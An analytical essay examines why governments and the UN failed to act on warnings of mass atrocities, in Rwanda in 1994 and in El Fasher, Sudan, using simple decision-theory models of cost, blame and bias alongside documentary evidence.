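The last column of the table roughly illustrates the effect of Somalia. The expected cost of an operation includes the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. Suppose an operation normally costs 5 and a disaster would add 50. A planner who puts the chance of disaster at 2% expects a cost of 6. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, he might raise his estimate to 14%, which doubles the expected cost to 12. His threshold for sending the limited force then rises from 30% to 60%, although nothing has changed in Rwanda and he cares about Rwandans as much as before.

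The Security Council authorised the Rwanda mission within days of the battle in Mogadishu. According to War on the Rocks, it made the mission much smaller and gave it far fewer resources than its planners had wanted. Annan wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues saw Dallaire's plan to raid the arms cache as having "the ingredients of a disaster akin to the failed raid" in Mogadishu. Casualties had also become more politically damaging in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times piece, the public did not want another African intervention, especially one involving the UN.

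Officials may have let one vivid battle change their estimates of the danger too much. The killing of the ten Belgian peacekeepers showed that the danger was real. But the French operation in June lost nobody, and Kuperman thinks that the tasks would not have been especially dangerous for properly equipped American troops once they had arrived.

The response to Somalia also made a second disaster more likely. Feil describes a UN force in Rwanda with few secure radios and no reserves of food, water, fuel or ammunition. If the lesson of Somalia was that weak missions are dangerous, the Security Council could have sent a strong mission or none, but it sent a weak one.

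Fear of another Somalia is therefore a real reason for caution about combat operations, but what it reveals about a leader's concern for the victims depends on how much it raises his estimate of the cost of intervening. A leader who doubles his estimate may be learning from experience. If he decides that no number of foreign lives would justify the risk of losing eighteen soldiers, his decision is also evidence of how much he values those lives.

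### The wider costs of military rescue

Valentino (2011) argues in *The True Costs of Humanitarian Intervention* that Americans have underestimated the costs of even successful interventions. Valentino's first concern is moral, because protecting civilians usually means helping an armed group that claims to represent them, and such groups commit abuses of their own. In August 1995, for example, Croatian forces trained by private American consultants drove more than 100,000 Serbs from their homes. Intervening forces also kill people themselves, as when US and UN troops killed at least 500 Somalis on the day of the Mogadishu battle and NATO air strikes killed about the same number of civilians in the 1999 Kosovo war.

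Intervention can also provoke the violence it is meant to stop, or encourage people to rise up in the hope of help that never comes. After the first President Bush urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein in 1991, Kurds and Shiites rebelled, American forces stayed out, and Saddam killed tens of thousands of them. Valentino also points to the damage to relations with Russia and China, which both opposed the Kosovo operation.

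Military intervention is also expensive. The American mission in Somalia cost more than $7 billion and saved perhaps 10,000 to 25,000 lives, or $280,000 to $700,000 per life saved. Vaccinating children against measles saves a life for about $224. Valentino would therefore give up military rescue in most cases and spend the money on public health, disaster relief and help for refugees.

Rwanda might have been one of the exceptions. If an intervention there had cost as much as the one in Somalia and saved the 125,000 lives Kuperman estimates, it would have cost $56,000 per life, less than half of Valentino's lowest estimate for Bosnia. That is still 250 times the cost of saving a life with measles vaccine. But the comparison counts against intervening only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on vaccines, and nobody in Washington in 1994 was choosing between the two. Most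 of Valentino's examples also come from later in the 1990s, so they can explain caution about Syria better than caution about Rwanda.

### Whether prevention is cheaper

One response to these costs is to act sooner. Brown and Rosecrance (1999) concluded in *The Costs of Conflict*, a volume for the Carnegie Commission, that prevention almost always costs less than late intervention. Drawing on their work, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports that other countries spent nearly $5 billion on Rwanda in the 1990s and at least ten times as much on Bosnia. Valentino's article appeared alongside one defending intervention, whose co-author agreed on the blog Duck of Minerva that early prevention protects civilians far more cheaply. He reserves armed intervention for cases where prevention has failed.

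Valentino objects that nobody knows in advance which places need prevention. The nine cases in Brown and Rosecrance are five failures of prevention, such as Bosnia and Rwanda, two early successes (Macedonia and Slovakia), and two mid-conflict successes (Cambodia and El Salvador). A study designed this way leaves out the many tense countries where money would have been spent on prevention although no war was coming. Even Macedonia and Slovakia may have been such countries.

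In a later estimate, SIPRI assumed that four preventive efforts would cost $2 billion a year, or $500 million each. Roughly 6% to 10% of the countries on the Early Warning Project's list will have a new mass killing within two years. Because the rest would be false alarms, a donor that acted in every listed country would pay for 10 to 17 efforts, or $5 billion to $8 billion, for each mass killing that was actually coming. Even if prevention always worked, that would be at least as much as the late response to Rwanda cost.

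The result changes when the calculation includes the losses of people living in the affected country. USIP cites the economist Paul Collier's figure of $64 billion for the national and regional cost of one civil war. If a mass killing does comparable damage, a 6% risk of it has an expected cost of $3.8 billion, and a $500 million effort is worthwhile even if it works only one time in seven. SIPRI, which includes lost output and deaths, estimates a net saving of $33 billion a year. The Copenhagen Consensus Center reports a benefit of about $11 for every dollar spent. Prevention looks like a bargain when the victims' losses are counted but a doubtful investment to a finance ministry that counts only its own spending, so this dispute about cost, too, is partly a dispute about H.

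### Wrong policies and a narrow menu

War on the Rocks points out that outsiders did a great deal in Rwanda before April 1994, and that much of it was the wrong thing. The scholar Bruce Jones calls Rwanda "a story about the failure of actions taken". American, French, Belgian and African diplomats put two years into the Arusha peace process. The agreement required the two armies to merge, although rumours of demobilisation had been causing mutinies since 1992. It also provided pensions and retraining for soldiers who lost their posts, which neither side could afford. The UN and the World Bank had to find the money and did not.

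Kuperman goes further and blames diplomats for pressing rulers to give up power almost overnight, which he thinks made extermination look like a way out to the extremists. He would have offered the rulers slower reform and safe retirement. If he is right, some measures had a negative effect, and a more determined West would have made things worse by pressing harder. More political will would not have helped officials who thought, as the US ambassador Madeleine Albright did in 1993, that both parties in Rwanda wanted peace.

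This explains inaction well in the months before the genocide, when outsiders were committed to an agreement and slow to see it failing, but not in the weeks after 6 April, when the agreement had collapsed. War on the Rocks itself says that armed intervention would by then have been comparatively straightforward.

Policymakers may also misjudge their options because they think mainly of military force. The World Peace Foundation's *The Pistol on the Wall* argues that force is the tool most closely identified with stopping atrocities and also the most compromised, politically and practically. It also argues that prevention suffers when officials treat it as an emergency. *How Mass Atrocities End* (De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) traces the focus on force to the Holocaust and Rwanda, which seem to suggest that atrocities end only in extermination or the killers' military defeat.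 Many other campaigns ended differently. Guatemala's army stopped once it had brought Maya communities under control. In Sudan's Nuba Mountains in 1992, exhaustion and a split within the regime helped end an attempt to destroy a people.

Some killers stopped because they had got what they wanted, which is little comfort, but these endings matter for estimating e. In East Pakistan in 1971, the killing was already declining when India invaded, so crediting the invasion with saving everyone who survived afterwards would exaggerate its effect. Where a regime is split, outsiders could also try measures that require no army, such as offering the less extreme faction a way out.

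In a reply published by Just Security, a long-standing advocate of R2P writes that analysts cannot find a case where outsiders got determined killers to change course while promising never to use force. He says that force or the threat of it worked in East Timor, Bosnia and Côte d'Ivoire. These are a few selected successes, but his point about promises is sound. A government can prepare measures short of force without announcing that it will never send troops.

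### Whether officials chose not to know

Uncertainty about costs and effects is a poor excuse for officials who could have reduced it and never tried. Feil's panel produced a troop estimate, a plan and a list of risks. Military planners could have attempted the same for a president in April 1994, using very few resources compared with any operation.

The decision rule shows why a leader's failure to ask planners whether an operation would work can be evidence of unwillingness. Suppose the risk is 50%, acting has a cost of 12, and the operation is equally likely to avert 40% of the harm or none of it. A leader who gives the harm a weight of 100 expects a benefit of 10 and refuses. If planners could tell him whether the operation would work, he would act in the good case, where the benefit is 20, and gain 8. Their advice is therefore worth 4 to him on average. A leader who gives the harm a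 weight of 40 would refuse even in the good case, where the benefit is only 8, so the advice is worth nothing to him and he has no reason to ask for it.

A leader who cares about preventing atrocities has a motive to find out the likely consequences of intervening. Without that motive, a leader can remain honestly uncertain indefinitely. Officials may also have innocent reasons for not asking. After Somalia, they may have felt sure they already knew the answer, or thought the risk too small to justify a planner's time. An official might also stay silent for fear of being blamed for whatever followed.

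Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities using dated records of White House requests to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, questions from UN headquarters to its military adviser, airlift estimates, and draft instructions to ambassadors.

| Order of events in the papers | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Leaders ask for options, planners report poor prospects, leaders refuse | Unclear or weak effects explain the refusal |
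| Leaders rule out troops and nobody asks for options | The uncertainty results from unwillingness, or from false confidence |
| Leaders refuse, then ask for a paper on the difficulties | The uncertainty is an excuse |
| Planners report a workable option and leaders refuse it | Leaders gave the victims too little weight, or feared the cost |

Researchers should also compare the failure to intervene with operations that the same officials wanted. By 8 April 1994, the United States was planning with France and Belgium to evacuate foreigners from Rwanda, and European troops began landing the next day. Rescuing one's own citizens from an airport is much easier than stopping a genocide, but the evacuation shows how quickly planners could work once leaders had decided to act.

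The sequence of events in Rwanda is partly known. An American diplomat who served there recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that he immediately told the State Department that the peacekeepers could restore order only with a new mission and the equipment for it. Washington therefore had at least the outline of an option early on. In late May, senior officials at an interagency meeting were discussing what colour to paint the armoured vehicles.

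The most revealing refusal came earlier, after Belgium asked in January and February 1994 for a stronger UN force with a broader mandate. The United States and Britain blocked the proposal before it reached a vote, citing the expense and the danger to peacekeepers. Kuperman considers this the only proposal with a good chance of averting the genocide. It would have taken about 3,500 more well-equipped troops, a cost of 3.5 on the scale used above. If those troops would have averted 70% of the harm, the threshold is just 5%.

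Kuperman, whose work shows how little a late rescue could have achieved, attributes this refusal to a lack of will. Yet the effects of intervening were less clear at the time than his verdict suggests. On 4 February, UN headquarters authorised Dallaire to help seize weapons, but by mid-March his force had captured only 16 guns and 100 grenades, because its rules required it to work with Rwandan police, who tipped off the militias. An official reading those results could have concluded either that more troops would achieve equally little or that the troops needed different rules. Files from those two months would be needed to establish whether anyone in Washington or London considered which conclusion was right before deciding to block the Belgian proposal.

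## The case that institutions avoid the risk of acting

An official can believe a warning, care about the people in danger and know of a plan that would probably work, and still have a good personal reason not to propose it. If he persuades his superiors to send troops, and soldiers die or the massacre never comes, he will bear the blame. If he stays quiet and the massacre happens, he will share the blame with many others. An organisation can therefore fail to act even when everyone in it cares about the people in danger.

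### An official's own threshold

Let F be what a false alarm would cost the official himself, in reputation or promotion, and M what a miss would cost him. If the probability of atrocity is p, raising the alarm costs him (1 − p) × F on average, and staying quiet costs him p × M. He does better to raise the alarm when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two penalties are equal, his threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If the penalty for a false alarm is four times the penalty for a miss, his threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Caring about the victims raises an official's penalty for a miss, M, because a massacre he might have prevented would trouble him, but a heavy enough penalty for false alarms can outweigh that.

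These thresholds are high compared with the accuracy forecasters can achieve. Harff's model was right in 51% of the cases it flagged, so an official with a threshold of 50% would forward its flags, but one with a threshold of 80% would ignore them all.

Sharing the blame for a miss also raises the threshold. Suppose a miss brings 100 units of blame and a false alarm brings 25, and the person who raised the alarm takes all 25.

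| People who share the blame for a miss | Each person's share | Threshold for raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 4 | 25 | 50% |
| 16 | 6.25 | 80% |

The sixteen officials in the last row may have the same evidence as the one in the first row and care just as much.

The formula also holds only if other people can tell a correct alarm from a false one. Often they can't, which is one reason for the fear of false alarms that George and Holl describe. If every alarm leads to successful prevention, and outsiders always take the quiet that follows as proof that nothing was going to happen, the official incurs the penalty F every time he raises one. His threshold then rises to F ÷ M, which is 100% when the penalties are equal, so he never raises the alarm.

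Investigators spread the blame for Rwanda widely. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* recounts that the 1999 UN inquiry criticised the Secretariat, the Security Council and the entire membership. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* blames UN staff for giving Council members inadequate information and guidance, Belgium for hastily pulling out its troops and championing a full withdrawal, and the United States for putting money ahead of lives. Kofi Annan's department had forbidden Dallaire's raid on the arms cache, yet Annan was Secretary-General by the time the inquiry reported. If the raid had gone ahead and peacekeepers had died, it would have been much easier to trace the decision to the people who approved it.

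The explanation predicts this, but that doesn't prove that anyone in January 1994 was thinking about his share of the blame. The explanation can be tested, because it also implies that organisations will raise too many alarms when one named person, such as a ship's lookout, is held responsible for missing a danger.

### Why UN officials thought caution was right

Michael Barnett's *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002) describes a less selfish kind of caution. Barnett, who had worked at the US mission to the UN, wanted to explain how well-meaning people there, himself included, had come to think that staying out of Rwanda was right. He argues that UN staff and diplomats had learned rules about when peacekeeping was appropriate. Peacekeepers needed a peace to keep and the consent of the parties, and they had to stay neutral. Somalia and Bosnia seemed to have shown what happened when the UN ignored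 these rules. Once fighting resumed in April 1994, officials saw Rwanda as a civil war and therefore unsuitable for peacekeeping under the rules.

Officials also feared for the UN itself. Another failed mission so soon after Somalia might have led the governments that paid for peacekeeping to stop supporting it, which would have left people in other countries without protection. Officials felt responsible, too, for the lives of the peacekeepers already in Rwanda. Many of them therefore saw protecting the organisation as a duty, and withdrawal as a painful but responsible choice.

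This reasoning can be sound. Suppose a rescue has an even chance of success and would save 100,000 people, but a failed one would end later missions that would have saved 300,000. On average, attempting the rescue would save 50,000 lives and lose 150,000. On those figures the official is right to be cautious, and anyone who disagrees has to dispute the figures.

There are good grounds for questioning the officials' reasoning. The failure in Somalia had not ended peacekeeping, since the UN still sent a mission to Rwanda. Officials also seem to have considered how a failed mission would damage the UN, but not how standing by would damage it. The UN was still answering for its inaction five years later. Barnett himself does not treat their reasoning as a full excuse. He holds the Secretariat partly responsible because it did not pass on Dallaire's view that reinforcements could stop much of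 the killing, so the Council heard little of the case for a rescue.

Unlike most other writers on Rwanda, Barnett heard how diplomats justified the decision to one another at the time. But he heard it mainly from the mission of a government that was pressing for withdrawal, and people who regret a decision have a reason to remember it as principled. His account is therefore better evidence of how officials justified their caution than of what first caused it.

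The UN's weak early-warning system made the rules harder to override, both in the months before the genocide and in its first weeks. When reports of systematic killing came in after 6 April, no office was responsible for asking whether Rwanda was still only a civil war. The lack of such an office also affected who could be blamed, because a person assigned to assess the risk of genocide must answer for missing it, and so moves from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

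### Biases in analysts and policymakers

Some of this caution may come from how people think about risk rather than how organisations reward them. In his 2008 review of research on cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement), Woocher concludes that analysts will tend to overestimate risks and policymakers to resist preventive action.

Picturing a massacre in detail is only one reason analysts may overestimate the risk. People remember the one coup that happened better than the twenty that might have happened but didn't. They tend to explain an aggressive act by aggressive intentions, overlooking the pressure a leader may be under, and to see a central plan where there was only coincidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios could lead experts to assign probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Country experts also tend to neglect base rates, such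 as the two or so major armed conflicts that began each year in the decades before Woocher wrote. This can make their estimates too high or too low, depending on the case.

The prediction about policymakers rests on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo, and they dislike a certain loss so much that they will often gamble to avoid it. According to the theory, a typical person would rather take a 50% chance of losing $22 than lose $10 for certain, even though the gamble loses $11 on average. Woocher points out that prevention often looks like this kind of choice to a policymaker. The money and effort it takes are a certain loss now, while the atrocity is a larger loss that may never come.

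But prospect theory predicts the opposite when a large loss is unlikely. People give small probabilities too much weight, which is how the theory explains why they buy insurance. At a risk of 6% to 10%, like that of the countries on the Early Warning Project's list, the same psychology could make a minister more willing to pay for prevention. Woocher's own advice fits this, since he suggests that analysts stress the possibility of bringing a risk close to zero, because people value a reduction from 15% to 10% more than one from 45% to 40%. The theory also concerns losses that people feel as their own, and a massacre abroad may not feel like a loss to a minister.

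Woocher describes another bias that is especially relevant to mass killing. When researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil, the amount was the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 or 2 million. The psychologist Paul Slovic reports that people give more in response to a story about one person in need than to the same story with statistics about other victims added. If policymakers react in this way, they will not respond much more strongly to a warning of 800,000 deaths than to one of 8,000. They could care a great deal about individual victims and still give too little weight to the total.

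Most of this evidence does not come from policymakers:

| Finding | Where the evidence comes from | Whom Woocher applies it to |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed scenarios seem more likely | Laboratory studies, and Tetlock's research on political experts | Warning analysts |
| People gamble to avoid a certain loss | Laboratory choices, which scholars have used to interpret foreign policy | Policymakers who could pay for prevention |
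| People are insensitive to large numbers | Experiments on payments and donations | Policymakers facing mass killing |
| People think past events were more foreseeable than they were | Experiments on judgement | Policymakers who assess their analysts |

Tetlock's experts are the closest match to the people who write atrocity warnings. None of the research Woocher cites tested policymakers deciding how to respond to such a warning. He calls his overall account "far from definitive", partly because some biases have no clear direction. He also thinks professional analysts are probably less biased than most people.

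Incentives could produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose an analyst and a minister agree that the risk of a massacre is 40%. The analyst's job is to warn, so a miss is four times as bad for her as a false alarm, and she warns whenever the risk is above 20%. For the minister, acting needlessly is four times as bad as failing to act, so he acts only above 80%. He will ignore this warning and any other between 20% and 80%, even though they agree about the evidence. If she doesn't state a probability, he can infer from her warning only that the risk is above 20%, so he has some reason to discount it.

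Organisations could study such mismatches, but Kahneman found little interest in doing so. Someone from the CIA once asked him to help improve the agency's analysis. He agreed on condition that one of its ten most senior people spend a whole day at the workshop, and he never heard back.

### Warning systems that nobody has to answer

Wulf and Debiel (2010), in *Systemic Disconnects*, asked why regional organisations, such as the African Union and the West African and East African blocs, make so little use of their own warning systems. They find that the advisers who produce the warnings are cut off from the people who decide. Decision-makers receive general reports on possible violence but need information suited to the choices they face. The systems also often fail to define whom they should alert and who should respond. An official risks little by ignoring a warning that nobody has a duty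 to answer.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation calls the wider problem "action aversion". It attributes this to misaligned incentives and a low tolerance for risk rather than weak evidence, and describes donors and governments asking for more data and more certainty before they act. By the time violence affects their existing aid programmes and provides that certainty, it is too late to prevent it. The Center does not test this diagnosis. It also lists limited political will among the causes, and says that in some places the obstacle is purely logistical because nobody has the capacity to respond quickly.

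Britain's attempt to make prevention a priority provides more detailed evidence. *Implementing conflict prevention*, by Johnstone and Walton, uses 41 policy documents, parliamentary debates and 29 interviews to examine why the policy failed between 2010 and 2015. In July 2011 three cabinet ministers approved a strategy that promised early warning, rapid response to crises and "upstream" prevention, or dealing with the causes of a conflict before it turns violent. Parliament and NGOs welcomed the strategy, but upstream prevention then largely disappeared. Only three of 14 related documents that departments published from 2012 to 2014 referred to the strategy.

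Part of the reason was that nobody had worked out what upstream prevention required officials to do. The Arab Spring also drew ministers and staff away to more urgent crises. The way departments measured success mattered too. The aid department had to spend at least 30% of its budget in fragile and conflict-affected states by 2014–15. It also had to justify projects with evidence of measurable results and value for money, which is hard to provide when the result is a war that doesn't break out. One adviser in the department recalled the attitude as "we have got to get the money out the door", because looking at the politics was too difficult.

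Johnstone and Walton examine the policy in South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and fell into civil war in 2013. That year it received £136 million in British aid, making it the eleventh-largest recipient. Officials there had no clear instructions on prevention, so they fell back on the familiar work of building state institutions, including a defence ministry that the South Sudanese government did not support. When the new British embassy tried to develop a coherent approach to reforming the security forces, managers in the aid department opposed it because they worried about Britain being associated with the growing violence.

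That last episode is a clear case of officials avoiding the risk of blame. The rest of the British failure has more to do with what the system rewarded. An official who spent his budget on a measurable project was considered to have done his job, whether or not the country was heading for war. Both problems can lead to inaction, but they need different remedies. Protecting officials from blame for false alarms would not help much if they still had to show measurable results within a few years.

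The British case also differs from Rwanda because the strategy concerned long-term prevention, so the study cannot show how officials would have treated a specific warning of a massacre. The study does not claim that a better British policy would have prevented the war, and it describes South Sudan as an especially difficult place to attempt prevention.

### Whether member states want cautious institutions

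Defenders of the political will explanation can accept all this and still hold governments responsible for how these institutions behave. Governments pay for the UN, write its mandates and influence who gets its senior posts. If they wanted officials to take risks for endangered civilians, they could reward those who did. A reviewer writing for openDemocracy says that UN officials cannot safely offend the powerful members of the Security Council, and reports having seen those who do "quickly stamped upon". On this view, F is high because governments make it high, and the institutional explanation describes how governments pass their unwillingness to act on to the officials who work for them.

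Several sources that stress institutions partly support this reply. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of Barnett's book and two others, finds a fairly convincing case that the UN was responsible for failing to stop the genocide. But it also finds in these books a devastating indictment of the leaders and citizens of the most powerful states, who did not create the conditions for the UN to do its job. Wulf and Debiel think the most important weakness of regional warning systems is probably that governments are unwilling or unable to react. They add that certain governments deliberately keep the regional bodies weak at early warning. When a government does this, the warning system's caution is a result that the government wanted.

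However, the reply works only for "do not want to", which is a different explanation from "are unable to". It also assumes that officials know what their governments want. Often they guess, as Dallaire's superiors did before he halved his troop request. Suppose an official thinks a proposal has a 10% chance of approval and keeps it to himself, when the true chance is 40%. The governments never see the proposal, so they can't correct him. An institution whose officials often guess too low will be more cautious than its member governments want, even if every official is trying to obey them.

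The handling of the January cable may be an example. Annan's department may well have judged France and the United States correctly, since both had favoured a small mission. But it rejected the raid without asking the Security Council, so most of the fifteen members had no chance to say what they wanted. The members themselves voted on 21 April to cut the force, so any caution in the Secretariat is a much weaker excuse for that decision.

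The British case is harder to attribute to a lack of will. Ministers chose prevention as a goal and put their names to it. They also adopted rules to control spending and show taxpayers what aid achieved, and these rules made prevention hard to justify, even without anyone opposing it. A critic could reply that ministers who really cared would have noticed and changed the rules, and Johnstone and Walton agree that political commitment was lacking. But they argue that this came partly from underestimating how hard the task was. If commitment fades because officials can't turn a goal into practical work, the lack of will is partly an effect of institutional failure and can't be its whole cause.

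Changing an institution's rules would help show how much of its caution comes from its members. The NYU Center on International Cooperation proposes clear thresholds for action that agencies agree on in advance. Suppose the UN required planners to send options to the Security Council within three days whenever the assessed risk of mass killing exceeded 30%. An official who followed the rule could hardly be blamed for a false alarm. If that reduced F from four times M to a quarter of M, his threshold would fall from 80% to 20%. Slovic goes further and wants laws that compel governments to act on news of genocide. Woocher replies that this is politically unrealistic, and that each crisis needs a response fitted to it, which leaves room for the same biases. A rule that only requires officials to present options avoids the second problem.

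If the Council then acted more often while governments' interests stayed the same, its earlier caution came largely from the institution. If the Council received the options on time and rejected them, the caution came from its members. Governments might also refuse to adopt the rule. Since it would commit them only to reading a list of options, a refusal would suggest that they preferred not to face the choice.

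## Cases that tell the explanations apart

No government has tried that experiment, but past cases in which one thing changed and others stayed roughly the same can stand in for it. If vague warnings caused the inaction, a more precise warning should bring a stronger response. If leaders doubted that acting would help, they should have asked for options and refused only after hearing that the options were poor. If leaders were unwilling to act, their response should change when the politics changes, even without new information. If institutions were too cautious, they should have dropped ambitious plans before anyone with the power to approve them saw them.

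### A precise warning about El Fasher

El Fasher is the capital of North Darfur in Sudan. Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias behind the Darfur killings of twenty years earlier. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab tracks the war by satellite. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of British MPs, the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond (2026), says that by July 2023 the lab expected the RSF to attack as many as 1.5 million people in and around El Fasher. The lab identified the Fur and Zaghawa peoples as the likely victims and thought the attack could begin as early as the coming dry season.

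By November 2023 the lab thought an assault was imminent, but the siege began the following spring and the city held out until October 2025. The main record of the 2023 briefings is Raymond's account, which he wrote after the massacre from his notes and messages. But the lab also published nearly 70 reports during the siege, so its warnings were on record before the city fell.

| Date | Warning or event | Response |
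|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The lab briefs Security Council members in private | British diplomats ask what could prevent a massacre; the Council sends no force |
| April 2024 | The lab reports that the RSF has burned nine villages and begun a siege | Two months later, the Council's Resolution 2736 calls for an end to the siege |
| Early 2025 | The lab warns the British foreign secretary's staff about Zamzam, a huge camp near the city | Britain issues no public warning that Raymond knows of; the RSF takes the camp in April |
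| 26 September 2025 | The lab tells British diplomats that the city is about to fall | Raymond's team drafts a cable for one of them to send to London |
| 26 October 2025 | The RSF takes the city | Britain calls an emergency Council session, adds £5 million in aid and later sanctions four RSF commanders |

RSF fighters then killed people in the streets, at the city's exits and in a hospital. A UN fact-finding mission interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and verified 25 videos, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN Sudan probe finds 'hallmarks of genocide' in El-Fasher*. allAfrica's *'Hallmarks of Genocide' Found in El Fasher, UN Investigators Detail Mass Killings* reports that in February 2026 the mission concluded that an intent to commit genocide was "the only reasonable inference". Its second report, in July, also found systematic abductions and mass gang rape. That month Amnesty International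 accused the RSF of crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing (allAfrica, *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'*, 2026).

Nobody knows how many people died. Henrys reports in *World ‘failing Sudan’, says Cooper as UN finds ‘acts of genocide’* that UN investigators documented more than 6,000 killings and thought the true number was probably much higher. Raymond's lab estimates that the number could be 60,000 or more, based on ground reports, UN figures, press reports and satellite images of more than 150 clusters that look like human remains. The clusters would have to average about 400 bodies each to account for 60,000 deaths, so the estimate must depend heavily on the other sources. The RSF spent months burning and burying corpses, which may make a full count impossible.

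Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds 'Hallmarks of Genocide' in Darfur* (2026) calls the atrocities "wholly predictable", and someone did predict them. The forecast narrowed from a season to a matter of weeks, which should have strengthened the response if vagueness had been the main obstacle. But by Raymond's account, the British diplomat who heard the September briefing was in despair because London had offered no options.

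Uncertainty about the date did matter, because it could keep an analyst from giving a warning. In the House of Commons International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Raymond recalls that in 2024 the Foreign Office told him to warn only once, when he was sure the city was falling. No analyst can meet that standard. If a besieged city has a 5% chance of falling in any given month, a warning that it will fall this month will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but the chance that it falls within 18 months is about 60%. An analyst who waits until he is sure of the month may therefore stay silent about a disaster that is more likely than not.

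Raymond himself blames "an absence of political will" to confront the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a close British partner that he says armed the RSF. In May 2024 he showed Foreign Office staff phone data linking RSF headquarters to Abu Dhabi. They asked him to publish it. He says they told him this was because the UAE was threatening Britain with consequences if Britain raised the matter itself.

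This is only Raymond's side of the conversation. Even Orinoco Tribune's *UK Officials Suppressed Intel Exposing Sudan Genocide To Protect Lucrative UAE Ties* (2026), which is hostile to British policy, acknowledges that the UAE denies supporting the RSF. But Fox News (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence had found an increase in Emirati arms transfers. If Raymond is right about the threats, Britain had an interest opposed to acting, like the diplomats who told Mukesh Kapila not to rock the boat over Darfur, and was not indifferent to the people of El Fasher.

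Some evidence suggests that even a statement could have helped. Raymond says his team saw RSF vehicles stop when the Council passed Resolution 2736, and a confidential source told them the UAE had ordered the pause. Tens of thousands of civilians, perhaps more than 100,000, fled during the pause. The RSF attacked again once it seemed clear that nobody would enforce the resolution. Satellite images can show that the vehicles stopped, but the claim that the UAE ordered it rests on one unnamed source.

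### The options Britain asked for

British officials and ministers did ask what they could do about El Fasher. At the July 2023 briefing, Raymond proposed moving a UN brigade from South Sudan before the roads dried out. He listed what it would need, including aircraft and field hospitals, and admitted that the Council would probably refuse. In 2024 a minister, Andrew Mitchell, asked for a list of people he should call. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a British charity that works to prevent identity-based violence, wrote the list with a colleague. As they were sending it, the prime minister called a general election, and the rules for election periods stopped Mitchell from continuing several things he had started.

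Officials also prepared a paper with four options for protecting civilians, including an international protection mechanism, and the government chose the least ambitious. Ferguson thinks the paper dates from September 2024, while press reports place it early in the war. There are at least four accounts of why Britain did so little:

| Source | Reason given | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
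| The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), Britain's aid watchdog | Political obstacles and too little administrative capacity | Unclear effects, or institutions |
| The Guardian | Cuts to the aid budget | Cost |
| Ferguson | A culture of hesitation, no strategy, and no penalty for indecision | Institutions |
| Raymond | The relationship with the UAE | Political will, in the form of an opposed interest |

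The watchdog's reason comes from ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan* (2025), and the Guardian's from Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025). Ferguson said explicitly that a shortage of resources was not the reason for the choice. When an MP asked whether ministers or the civil service were at fault, she said both.

It would help to know who made the choice, but Ferguson does not know. If ministers saw all four options and picked the weakest, their reasons would need explaining. If officials chose without asking, ministers had no chance to show what they were willing to do. Ferguson believes the decision came within weeks of a speech in which David Lammy, then foreign secretary, promised the Security Council that Britain would not forget Sudan.

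Britain faced at least one real political obstacle. In ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review*, the government points out that Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians that every other Security Council member supported. The veto is a good reason for not sending a UN force, but it can't explain why Britain did not publicly warn of an imminent massacre, since Britain could have done so without any other country's vote.

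### What changed with the politics in Britain

Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, in the middle of the siege. Raymond told the House of Commons International Development Committee that he saw no difference between the two governments. This counts against blaming one party or one foreign secretary. An alliance that both parties valued would explain the lack of difference, but so would civil servants giving both the same cautious advice. Ferguson did notice a dip in activity, which she attributes to the election rules and poor preparation for the new government.

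Raymond says there was no public demand for action in 2025, unlike in the mid-2000s, when students, celebrities and religious leaders in the Save Darfur campaign demanded peacekeepers. He thinks this is the important difference between the two periods. Information about Darfur was far better in 2025, yet the response was weaker. But other things had changed too, including the UAE's role, and the earlier response had also come late.

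The fall of El Fasher provides another test of the explanations. By June 2026 the RSF was threatening El Obeid, a city in the neighbouring Kordofan region, and governments reacted more quickly than they had over El Fasher. In a written answer of 17 November 2026, UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), the British government says it co-founded a coalition in February to prevent atrocities in Sudan, called for an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council in July, and helped to renew the fact-finding mission's mandate in October.

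By the time of the warnings about El Obeid, everyone had seen what the RSF did after taking a city. That raised both p, the estimated probability of a massacre, and B, the political damage from standing by again. The warnings themselves were not obviously more precise than those about El Fasher.

In June 2026 Raymond still wanted Britain to take the politically riskiest step and name the UAE as the source of the RSF's main weapons. The government had not done so, and that month it said only that it had repeatedly called on "all international actors" to stop supplying arms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sudan* (2026). Britain did more where it risked little but held back where it would offend a partner, as one would expect if it had an opposed interest.

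### A public warning about Ukraine

The American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were even more precise and much more public. They concerned a war rather than an atrocity, but they show what happens when a powerful government sends the warning itself. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, recalls that American agencies identified the likely invasion, its timing and several forms it might take. The CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning, and Washington declassified intelligence unusually quickly. Yet the heaviest sanctions and most of the lethal aid to Ukraine came only after Russian troops crossed the border.

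The warnings did have some effect. Governments were planning sanctions before the invasion, and at least one company moved its people before the fighting began. The officer was then leading that company's intelligence team, which predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours.

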